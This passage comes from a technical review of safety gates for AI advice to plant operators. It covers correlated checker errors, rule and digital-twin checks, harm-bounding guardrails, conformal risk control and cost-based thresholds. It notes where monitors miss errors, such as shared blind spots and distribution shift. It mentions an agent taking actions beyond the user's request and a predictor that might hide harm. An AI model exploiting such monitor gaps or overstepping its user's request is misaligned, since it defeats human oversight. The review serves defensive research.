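Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their mistakes are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both models. If the less accurate model makes every mistake that the other makes, the figure is 5%. A correlation of 0.26 between their mistakes would give 2.2%, more than four times the independent figure.

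Gorbett and colleagues measured that average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families, compared with 0.36 within a family. They used 15 models whose internals can be inspected, and read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Choosing a checker from another family reduced the rate at which both models accepted a false claim only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and a different way of reading the judgements reversed the difference. The rate varied from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, so the accuracy of the particular models mattered more than their family. A plant would do better with an accurate checker from the same family than with a poor one from another family.

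Other studies also find that models fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when the models came from different companies, so better models may not be better at catching each other's remaining errors.

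Adding more models helps little when they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to about 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. People also disagree about some of these sentences, so part of the shared error may reflect debatable answers.

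Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, which leave less room for interpretation. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Testing checkers two at a time can therefore miss errors that the whole panel makes. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, against 90.5% for the best model alone.

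*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of whether research and coding work met written criteria. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. The low overlap is encouraging, but it does not mean the errors are independent. Two checkers that each erred independently on 10% of items would share only about 5% of their combined errors. None of these studies used advice to plant operators, so a plant would have to measure the overlap on its own cases.

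Studies suggest that a model is a poor judge of its own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking helped least when a model reviewed its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reviewers searched for 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, and a weak outside model did no better than the original. The gain may therefore come as much from the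 reviewer's strength as from its being a different model.

Whether a checker catches an error also depends on the evidence it uses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a case in which the first model and its checker agree because both rely on the same out-of-date source. Similarly, two models from different companies will both report that a drum is full if they rely on the same sensor and it is stuck at full. Even a second copy of the first model could find the error if it compared the flows into and out of the drum.

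A plant can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the valve is open" and "the valve is closed". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if the two models both do this, they share an error. The method cannot detect the more dangerous case in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

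### Rules and procedures

Software can check a proposed action against written rules without relying on a language model's judgement. In the chemical-plant study, the assistant had to submit a record with each proposed action. Software then checked whether the record was complete, whether the cited measurements were in a trusted log, whether the record named the relevant hazard, and whether procedures allowed the action in the plant's current state. A diagnosis written by a language model did not count as evidence. If an action failed a check, the software returned the reasons and the assistant could try again, with at most four proposals per decision.

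The check determines whether the written rules permit an action, so its reliability depends on those rules. An action can meet every requirement and still be wrong for the fault at hand. When Vyas and Mercangöz submitted a deliberately improper proposal in each of 20 scenarios, the software blocked 12. It caught attempts to bypass protective systems, requests for emergency measures without the required evidence, and skipped procedure steps. Such rules are good at stopping known kinds of bad action, regardless of how confident the model is.

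Computer networks have stronger checks of this kind, because software can calculate, before anyone applies a proposed change, whether it would cut a connection. Even there, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) found much more complete evidence for assistants that diagnose problems than for those that change the network.

### Simulating the proposed action

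A plant simulation addresses the chance of harm directly by forecasting what a proposed action would do, given the plant's current state. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) proposed passing an action to the plant only after a simulation shows it is safe. Vyas and Mercangöz compared this approach with the alternatives. Their digital twin simulated the next 30 minutes with and without the action. If no proposal fully restored normal operation, the software could use the best one that improved on doing nothing.

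The table gives the number of plant shutdowns in 20 fault scenarios. Without intervention, the plant shut down in 18 of them. The model judge was a second call to the same model that had proposed the action.

| Model proposing actions | No check | Model judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
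| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Each scenario ran once per combination, so differences of one or two shutdowns mean little. The digital twin and the rules helped GPT-5 nano when it made repeated decisions, but having the model judge itself did not. No check was best in every case. In three of the five rows, there were more shutdowns when the digital twin was added to the rules, perhaps because it blocked some useful actions. All the models were small, and stronger ones might benefit differently.

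Llama's large improvement may have come from the required record and the feedback, which could have prompted it to act. When a single pump failed, the unchecked model did nothing, but with the rules in place it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the rules detected wrong advice.

The digital twin also had the advantage of being an exact copy of the simulated plant, including the hidden fault. A real twin would have to infer the fault from instrument readings. GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in 15 of the 20 scenarios. In the other five, a twin that relied on the model's first choice would have simulated the wrong fault, and the check would have repeated the adviser's mistake. Real twins are also imprecise, as the one in Texas was. Samani and Atkeson therefore argue that passing a simulator check guarantees nothing until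 someone has compared the simulator's forecasts with real outcomes.

Time is another limit. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the software made its decisions, which took about two to three minutes each on average with GPT-5 nano and the digital twin. In the fastest scenario, the plant shut down seven minutes after the fault. A 30-minute forecast can also miss slow damage. In two runs without the twin, repeated adjustments drained a drum elsewhere in the plant and caused a shutdown after about four hours.

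A single simulation gives only a forecast. To estimate the probability of harm, a designer could repeat the simulation from many plausible starting states, with different faults and sensor errors, and count how often the plant crosses a safety limit. This would take more computing time, and the result would still depend on how realistic those starting states were.

### Collecting the error rates

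All these methods need a record of how often they have been right. Samani and Atkeson advise storing each recommendation as the model first wrote it, before any check changes it, and continuing to examine a random sample of the advice that passes. A plant that investigates only flagged advice will never count the wrong advice that its gate let through. The results apply only to the model, the plant and the kinds of situation that produced them, so new measurements are needed after a model update.

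Measuring a checker's catch rate is slow because errors are rare. With a 2% error rate, 1,000 carefully reviewed recommendations contain about 20 wrong ones. If the checker catches 18 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

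## Bounding the risk when the estimate itself may be wrong

The estimates that a gate relies on can be badly wrong, as the wide range for the checker's catch rate showed. A designer can allow for this by calculating an upper bound on the risk, a figure that the true risk will rarely exceed. One way is to compare several explanations of what is happening in the plant and act on the worst plausible one. Conformal methods instead use past cases with known outcomes to choose the gate's cut-off. Both approaches come with a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only under conditions that an emergency may not meet.

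### When an average hides the dangerous explanation

Suppose a feedwater pump has stopped and an assistant recommends restarting it. Three theories fit the instrument readings. Each theory is a description of the plant that predicts, among other things, how likely an action is to cause harm. A theory's weight is the probability that it is true, given the evidence so far.

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm from a restart |
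|---|---|---|
| A false signal stopped the pump | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| The pump has a worn bearing | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| A pipe beyond the pump has cracked | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The weighted average is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.0145. A gate with a limit of 0.05 would pass the recommendation, even though one of the theories predicts that a restart will probably cause harm.

The average is the correct probability if the weights are correct. But the weights depend partly on how plausible each theory seemed before the evidence, and operators may have little idea how often their plant's pipes crack. If the correct weights were 0.10 for the cracked pipe and 0.82 for the false signal, the average would be 0.062 and the gate would stop the restart.

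*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares competing theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which one. Averaging their predictions works if the majority agrees with that member, but it can fail badly if most disagree. Acting on the most pessimistic prediction is safe in both cases, but it lets any far-fetched theory block an action.

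### Keeping the plausible theories

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose uses the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that are still plausible. It ranks the theories from the likeliest down and keeps theory number n if

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w is a theory's weight and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. In words, a theory stays if its weight is at least the share α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories. The guardrail then takes the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts, and rejects the action if this exceeds the limit. It repeats the calculation for every proposed action, because ordinary safety tests are only "spot checks", as Bengio writes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

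In the pump example, the worn bearing has 8.2% of the combined weight (0.08 ÷ 0.98) and the cracked pipe has 2%. With α at 0.05, the guardrail drops the cracked pipe. The highest remaining prediction is then 0.02, so the restart passes. With α at 0.01, the guardrail keeps the cracked pipe, whose prediction of 0.6 is far above the limit, and rejects the restart.

The guarantee depends on the true theory's prior weight, which is its weight before any evidence. Let δ be the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate. If α is less than δ times this prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory. While the true theory remains, the highest prediction is at least the true chance of harm.

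The proof works because data generated by the true theory are unlikely to count heavily against it. The chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The observations do not have to be independent, which suits a plant, where each reading depends on earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent observations. It needs no α and uses the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm, which in the example is the cracked pipe. However, its bound holds only after enough data have been collected, and the proof does not specify how much data that takes.

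The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero, so it does not cover a fault that none of the theories describes. α must also be small enough relative to that weight. If the true theory's prior weight is 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.005. With the 0.01 used to catch the cracked pipe, the guarantee would be slightly less than 90%. A designer does not know which theory is true, so they have to assume a minimum prior weight for it. A longer list is less likely to omit the true theory, but it also spreads the prior weight more thinly, so α has to be smaller.

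If harm is rare, a good safety record does little to rule out a higher harm rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers 520 trials without harm and two possible harm rates, 0.1% and 0.05%. The clean record multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, so if both rates were equally likely at the start, the higher one would still have a probability of about 44%. By the same formula, reducing the odds to one in twenty would take about 6,000 trials without harm.

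### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a standard toy problem named after the slot machine. A software agent had up to 25 turns and could pull one of ten arms on each. Each arm had ten features that were either on or off, and a hidden list of zeros and ones determined which features added to the reward. An arm's reward varied randomly around an average equal to the number of those features it had on. The 1,024 possible lists were the theories, all equally likely at the start, and each reward gave the agent evidence about which one was true.

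If a reward exceeded a limit set near the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Since the agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, it tended to choose arms that were more likely to cause an explosion. Each guardrail blocked arms whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was too high. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared their guardrail with one that used the weighted average and one that used the true list.

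The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward, but it rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. In a separate check, large values of α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding.

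The experiment therefore shows no clear advantage for the more cautious rule over averaging, but the test favoured averaging. The hidden list was equally likely to be any of the 1,024, so the starting weights were exactly right. In a plant they would be rough guesses, which is the situation the cautious rule is meant for. With 1,024 equally likely theories, however, guaranteeing 95% confidence requires α below 0.00005, and values close to 0 stopped the agent from doing much at all.

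Even the guardrail that used the true risk had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk on each action. If every action carries that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns is 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%. The risk limit for each recommendation therefore has to account for how many recommendations an operator will follow.

### Open problems and later work

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. The first is overcaution, because a simple theory can fit all the data and still predict harm from harmless actions. It is also hard to calculate the weights of realistic theories and to find the worst plausible theory quickly. A complete description of something like a power plant may be too large to use, so the method would have to work with partial explanations. Designers would also need to turn a written definition of harm into something software can estimate, and to correct for errors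 in those estimates, which the system proposing the actions might learn to exploit.

One suggested remedy for overcaution is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes acting risky. It proves that the agent, when acting for itself, does not cause any simply describable event until a mentor has caused it. Practical versions are still future work because the agent uses an idealised prior that no computer can calculate exactly.

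LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is first trying to build a guardrail that can be attached to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the guardrail compares the probability of harm, p, if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by a set amount.

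Suppose the chance of harm in the pump example is 0.001 without the advice and 0.0145 with it. The log-odds of harm rise by 2.7, so the odds become about 15 times as high. A limit of 2 on the rise in log-odds would stop this advice, which passed the fixed limit of 0.05. But this design uses an averaged probability, so a looser limit could still miss the cracked pipe.

The design also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that situations where withholding is risky need a separate analysis. A plant with a fault is often in such a situation, as the chemical-plant simulations showed when plants shut down without intervention.

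The main theorem in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) bounds the chance that training produces an AI system that understates harm in a coordinated way, as it might if it had developed hidden goals. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not cover one-off honest mistakes. The proof also measures safety against what the available data support, and those data may not reveal the relevant hazards. Honest mistakes and missing data are the main concerns in a control room, so the theorem would help an operator much less than a well-tested guardrail.

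### Setting a cut-off from past cases

Conformal prediction does not require a theory of how the plant works. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as a way to quantify a model's uncertainty with no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the statistician Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it over decades.

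To use the method in a gate, a plant could collect 99 wrong recommendations that were not used to build the gate (held-out cases). The gate gives each one a risk score, and the plant sets the cut-off at the tenth-lowest. New recommendations that score below the cut-off pass. A new wrong recommendation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of landing in the bottom ten and passing the gate. This 10% is the guaranteed miss rate. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poorly calibrated, because the method uses only their order. It also holds if the scores are poor at separating wrong advice from correct advice, but the gate then stops a lot of correct advice.

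Guaranteeing a low miss rate requires many held-out errors. With n held-out errors, the lowest miss rate that a usable cut-off can guarantee is 1 ÷ (n + 1). Guaranteeing a rate of 10% therefore requires at least nine errors, 1% requires 99 and 0.1% requires 999.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Cases drawn at random from the same source satisfy this condition. The condition fails if a plant's new cases are harder than the held-out ones, and new errors may then be more likely to get low risk scores.

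*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to bound the average of a loss, such as the harm from actions that pass a gate. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, applied it to an AI agent that operates a phone. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed tap or text entry, and the agent carries out those at or below a cut-off. The software chooses the highest cut-off for which

(harmful held-out actions that pass + 1) ÷ (all held-out actions + 1) ≤ ε

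where ε is the harm rate that the user accepts. With 999 held-out actions and ε at 1%, at most nine harmful ones may pass. When the gate rejects an action, a second model recommends that the agent ask the user to confirm, reconsider or stop.

This rate is the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and passed by the gate, so its denominator includes the actions the gate rejects. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the gate passes 100, ten of them harmful, the rate is 1%, but 10% of the actions carried out are harmful. Feng and colleagues say that a setting of 1% ensures that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, which is a stronger claim than their formula supports. A plant would have to be careful with the same distinction, because an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time meets a 2% target without any gate.

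The original method also requires that a stricter cut-off never increase the loss. A plant that counts the harm from withholding good advice would break this rule, because a stricter gate causes more of that harm while preventing other harm. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) provides guarantees that can apply to such losses.

### Language models that decline to answer

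A valid guarantee may be impossible if the model makes too many mistakes. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) reports tests of six open-weight models on extracting information from text, answering questions and classifying inputs. The software withheld answers whose confidence scores fell below a cut-off. The cut-off had to give 90% confidence that the average error among the released answers would stay below a target of 20% or less. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, the most successful statistical method found a suitable cut-off in 80 (11.2%). In the main test, all 80 met their targets on new cases from the same dataset.

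Many of the other combinations were bound to fail without heavy abstention. If a share μ of the answers is wrong and the target is ε, even a perfect gate has to withhold at least

(μ − ε) ÷ (1 − ε)

of them. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the models were wrong 44.1% of the time on average. Reaching a 10% target would require withholding at least 37.9% of the answers. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time needs to lose only 1.9% of its advice to reach 0.1%, but the figure rises to 9.9% if its error rate reaches 10% during an unusual event. Real gates have to withhold more than this, because they also stop some correct answers. The models that Kotte tested were small or old by current standards, and more accurate models can meet stricter targets.

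*IntroConformal* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for models that interpret images. The measured risk stayed below the guaranteed level, but the models abstained more often as the target became stricter. These results support the mathematics when the test cases resemble the held-out ones. Neither study tested advice to plant operators.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

Distribution shift is a change in the kind of cases between calibration and use. Kotte measured its effect by setting the cut-off on one dataset and applying it to another. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts its cut-off after each released answer also exceeded the target in 14, but when the change was gradual, it reduced the number of violations from 15 to one in 25 tests.

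A more cautious monitor met the target in all 16 transfers. It released an answer only when its record justified it, and it received the correct result for every case, including withheld ones. Kotte proves that a method that receives results only for the answers it releases cannot guarantee the target under arbitrary shift unless it releases nothing. In a plant, experts would therefore also have to review the withheld advice, quickly enough to help during the same event.

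Replacing or retraining the language model can cause a shift even if the plant stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines guardrails that keep their old threshold after such an update. At all three amounts of training tested, training on one set of safety data damaged the guardrails more than general training did. A plant should therefore recalibrate its gate even after an update meant to make the model safer.

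Recommendations from the same incident can also violate exchangeability because they may all rely on one faulty sensor. As a result, 50 errors from one incident can be much less informative than 50 from different incidents. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a gate for passing steps from a small language model to a larger one. Its developers calibrated it for good average accuracy and do not claim a conformal guarantee, partly because they had not verified that the steps of a task were exchangeable. Feng and colleagues split their data by blocks of related actions to reduce this problem.

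### Rare emergencies

Even if the held-out cases include the right share of emergencies, the guarantee covers only an average over all cases. If emergencies make up 1% of the cases, a gate with a target error rate of 1% could fail in all of them and still meet that target. A guarantee for each specific situation would solve this, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* notes that none is possible without further assumptions about the data.

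Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, found a comparable problem in medicine. Their software estimated which lung-cancer patients would die within two years and cleared the low-risk ones without human review. Of the 123 patients, 28 died. The researchers adjusted the scores to match the death rate in a sample of these patients and used one cut-off for everyone. For one of the two models tested, the adjustment reduced the share of patients needing review from 100% to 42.5%. For 91% of patients, the outcomes the software considered possible included the true one, which met the 90% target. But the software cleared 39% of the patients who died without review.

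This was consistent with the overall guarantee. If dangerous cases make up a share π of all cases and the overall error rate is ε, the software is guaranteed to recognise the danger in at least 1 − ε/π of them. For these patients, that is 1 − 0.10/0.228 = 56%. If 2% of an assistant's recommendations are wrong, an overall error rate of 1% guarantees only that the gate recognises at least half of them, and an error rate of 2% does not guarantee that it recognises any.

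Li and colleagues also tried a separate cut-off for the patients who died. The share of these patients that the software cleared fell to 1.7%, but 95.6% of all patients then needed review. A 10% error rate requires at least nine deaths in the held-out cases. When there were fewer, as in about three-quarters of the random samples, the software had to treat death as possible for every patient. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere because they are averages over repeated splits of one small group, but the minimum of nine deaths still applies at that error rate.

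A plant would face a much larger shortage of cases. To guarantee a 1% miss rate in emergencies, it would need 99 wrong recommendations from emergencies. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time in such events, experts would have to review about 990 emergency recommendations to find them, and no plant should have that many real emergencies. A training simulator could supply the cases, but the guarantee would then cover real emergencies only if they were exchangeable with the simulated ones.

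## Setting the threshold and deciding what the operator sees

Even when the error rate is guaranteed, someone still has to choose which rate to accept. That choice depends on how much correct advice helps, how much harm wrong advice does, and how often operators follow the advice.

### A threshold from costs

Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Correct advice brings a benefit B. Wrong advice costs H if the operator follows it, and operators follow wrong advice at a rate f. If the gate withholds the recommendation, the operator carries on without it, which counts as zero. The expected value of showing the recommendation is

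(1 − p) × B − p × f × H

Showing it pays when this is above zero, or

p < B ÷ (B + fH)

Suppose B is 1 and H is 200 (invented values). If operators in one control room follow 10% of wrong recommendations, the threshold there is 1 ÷ 21 = 0.048. If operators in a second control room follow 43%, it is 1 ÷ 87 = 0.011. A recommendation with a 2% chance of being wrong should therefore pass in the first room but not in the second, even if the model and the plant are identical.

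H is an average that already includes the chance that following wrong advice does no harm. For example, a 10% chance of an accident with a loss of 2,000 gives an H of 200. A designer who replaced p with a simulator's probability of harm would count the chance of harm twice.

The formula is a variant of one from medicine. In Pauker and Kassirer's original model, described in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Doctors have not used the model widely because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from those seen in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that the thresholds differ partly because people do not weigh benefits and harms equally. If a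 plant gives harm twice the weight of benefit, the threshold falls from 0.048 to 0.024.

Choosing a threshold directly does not avoid these judgements, because any threshold implies a weighting of harms, as Horvitz points out in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. A plant that picks 1% because it sounds cautious is treating the harm from a followed error as 230 times the benefit of correct advice if f is 0.43, or 990 times if f is 0.1.

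The formula also assumes that operators follow all correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates the rate at which people follow correct advice from the rate at which they follow wrong advice. If g is the rate for correct advice, the threshold becomes gB ÷ (gB + fH). With g at 0.8 and f at 0.1, the threshold is 0.038. If operators cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice, g equals f and the threshold is only 0.005, however often they follow the advice.

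A single average for f also hides differences between people and situations. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that estimates, for each case, how likely the person is to accept advice that contradicts their first judgement. The adviser uses this estimate to decide whether to offer the advice. The method requires the person to reach a first judgement before seeing any advice, which takes time in an emergency.

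### What the formula leaves out

Advice can lose value while the gate checks it and the operator considers it. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) accounts for this loss in its methods for Vista, a system for NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion. If a problem appeared while the engines were firing, continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean.

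Horvitz and Barry define the value of displaying information as the expected value of the action the operator would likely take after seeing it, minus that of the action they would likely take without it. Both values depend on how long the operator takes to read the display and act, so even accurate, relevant information can have a negative value. Expert trainers took a Bayesian network of the possible faults and removed the connections that trainees would not know about, to predict what trainees would do.

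For live monitoring, Horvitz and Barry preferred a simpler measure that assumes an expert operator, partly because modelling operators took so much work. The second version of Vista went into service in 1993. When the probability of a fault exceeded a small threshold, Vista listed the possible faults and ranked the available actions. Horvitz and Barry write that users were enthusiastic, but they give no figures on whether decisions improved.

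Another omission is how one decision affects later ones. A needless question may make the operator less attentive later, and a long run of good advice may raise f. *When not to help* (2025) models a series of decisions in which an adviser can speak or stay silent and a person may or may not follow the advice. But it assumes that the advice is always right, so it cannot show how a gate should balance the operator's future attention against the risk of a wrong recommendation now.

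The costs are also uncertain. Suppose H is probably 200, but there is a 10% chance that it is 2,000. The expected cost is then 380, and with f at 0.1 the threshold falls from 0.048 to 0.026. The unlikely outcome accounts for more than half of the expected cost, and a plant usually has the least data about it.

### When a question is worth asking

Horvitz added asking as a third option between acting and not acting. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing at low probabilities, asked at intermediate ones and opened the calendar at high ones. Doctors face a similar choice when a test is available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that a test for tuberculosis splits the treatment threshold into two, whose positions depend on the test's accuracy.

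For a safety gate, suppose that a required check costs c in time and effort and reduces the follow rate for wrong advice from f to f′. Asking is better than passing when p is above

c ÷ [(f − f′) × H]

and better than withholding when p is below

(B − c) ÷ (B + f′H)

The table uses B = 1, H = 200 and f = 0.43.

| Follow rate after the check (f′) | Cost of the check (c) | Pass | Ask | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
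| 0.10 | 0.2 | Below 0.003 | 0.003 to 0.038 | Above 0.038 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | Below 0.011 | Never | Above 0.011 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | Below 0.011 | Never | Above 0.011 |

In the first row, a quick and effective check lets the gate show much riskier advice than it could without one. In the second, the check takes so long that it uses up most of the benefit. In the third, people follow wrong advice almost as often after the check as before it, so the check only adds work.

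### Two three-way gates from 2026

Two recent systems make three-way decisions in different ways. Both were built for AI systems that carry out actions themselves, and neither was tested in a control room. If one of them lets a bad action through, the AI carries it out, whereas an operator can still refuse bad advice.

SafeGate screens spoken or written commands to household robots. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, have a language model list the hazards of the task, the surroundings and the person whom the robot is serving. The software matches each hazard to a library of conditions that would prevent it. It then goes through these rules in order and uses the first that applies:

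1. Reject the command if nothing can prevent a severe hazard, as with an order to throw a knife at someone.
2. Defer to a person if it is unclear whether anything can prevent a severe hazard.
3. Defer if the library has no entry for a hazard.
4. Defer if critical information is missing.
5. Defer if the model is unsure about a critical hazard.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

An authorised command comes with conditions that the software checks before and during the robot's movements. The rules contain no probabilities, and the same list of hazards always leads to the same decision. But the list comes from a language model, so a hazard the model leaves off the list can get past all six rules.

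Obi and colleagues tested the gate on 230 invented tasks. They compared it with two existing robot safety systems and with two general-purpose models prompted to make the same three-way decision.

| System | Unsafe tasks authorised | Safe tasks authorised | Ambiguous tasks deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate (using GPT-4o) | 0% | 92.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 51.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0% | 12.0% | 71.7% |
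| SELP | 26% | 85.5% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate was much better than the general-purpose models at letting safe tasks through, but much worse at asking about ambiguous ones, such as bringing someone a bottle with unknown contents. With 100 unsafe tasks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. SafeGate also blocked all 30 tasks in a household simulator, but all of them were hazardous, so the test could not measure false stops. The trials with a real robot produced only qualitative results.

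Safety Sentry has an adjustable cut-off instead. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small language model to review each step that an AI agent proposes in office software. The model gives probabilities for three decisions: execute, ask and refuse. If refuse is the most probable, the software refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = P(execute) ÷ [P(execute) + P(ask)]

and executes the step if q is at least τ, the cut-off. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for execute, 0.3 for ask and 0.1 for refuse. Then q is 0.67, so the software asks if τ is 0.68 and executes if τ is 0.5.

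The formula has a weakness in high-stakes use because q ignores the probability of refuse. With probabilities of 0.45 for execute, 0.15 for ask and 0.40 for refuse, q is 0.75 and the step goes ahead at either cut-off. Plant staff who treated the 0.40 as a real chance of serious harm would not want the step to go ahead.

Chen and colleagues collected 9,203 steps from nine office services and several public test sets. Two language models labelled the steps, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. Safety Sentry made the right decision on 91% of the 1,436 test steps. It asked about 5% of the steps it should have executed, executed 5% of those it should have asked about, and refused 93% of those it should have refused. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right on 73%, but it had not been trained on these labels.

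On an email service that Chen and colleagues had kept out of the training data, accuracy fell to 85% and the share of needless questions rose to 16%. The cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of error also differed between services, at 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a support-ticket system. Chen and colleagues say that users have to set the cut-off by hand and may need trial and error. A plant would have to do this in a simulator.

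### Separate gates for plans and actions

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two gates for robots. A decision gate checks whether the plan makes sense in context, and an action gate keeps each command within physical limits. Both are needed because a sensible plan can include a physically unsafe step, and a plan can address the wrong fault even when every step is within limits. In a plant, the decision gate could check whether a recommended procedure fits the diagnosis, and the action gate could check each valve position or temperature setting.

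Two strict gates can block too much. If each one independently stops 5% of correct recommendations, together they stop almost 10%. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. If the gates share information, the decision gate can let the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it a metre away from the child. Kim and colleagues argue for this design but report no experiment showing how well it works.

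### Questions that people wave through

When a gate requires approval too often, people can learn to approve without thinking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

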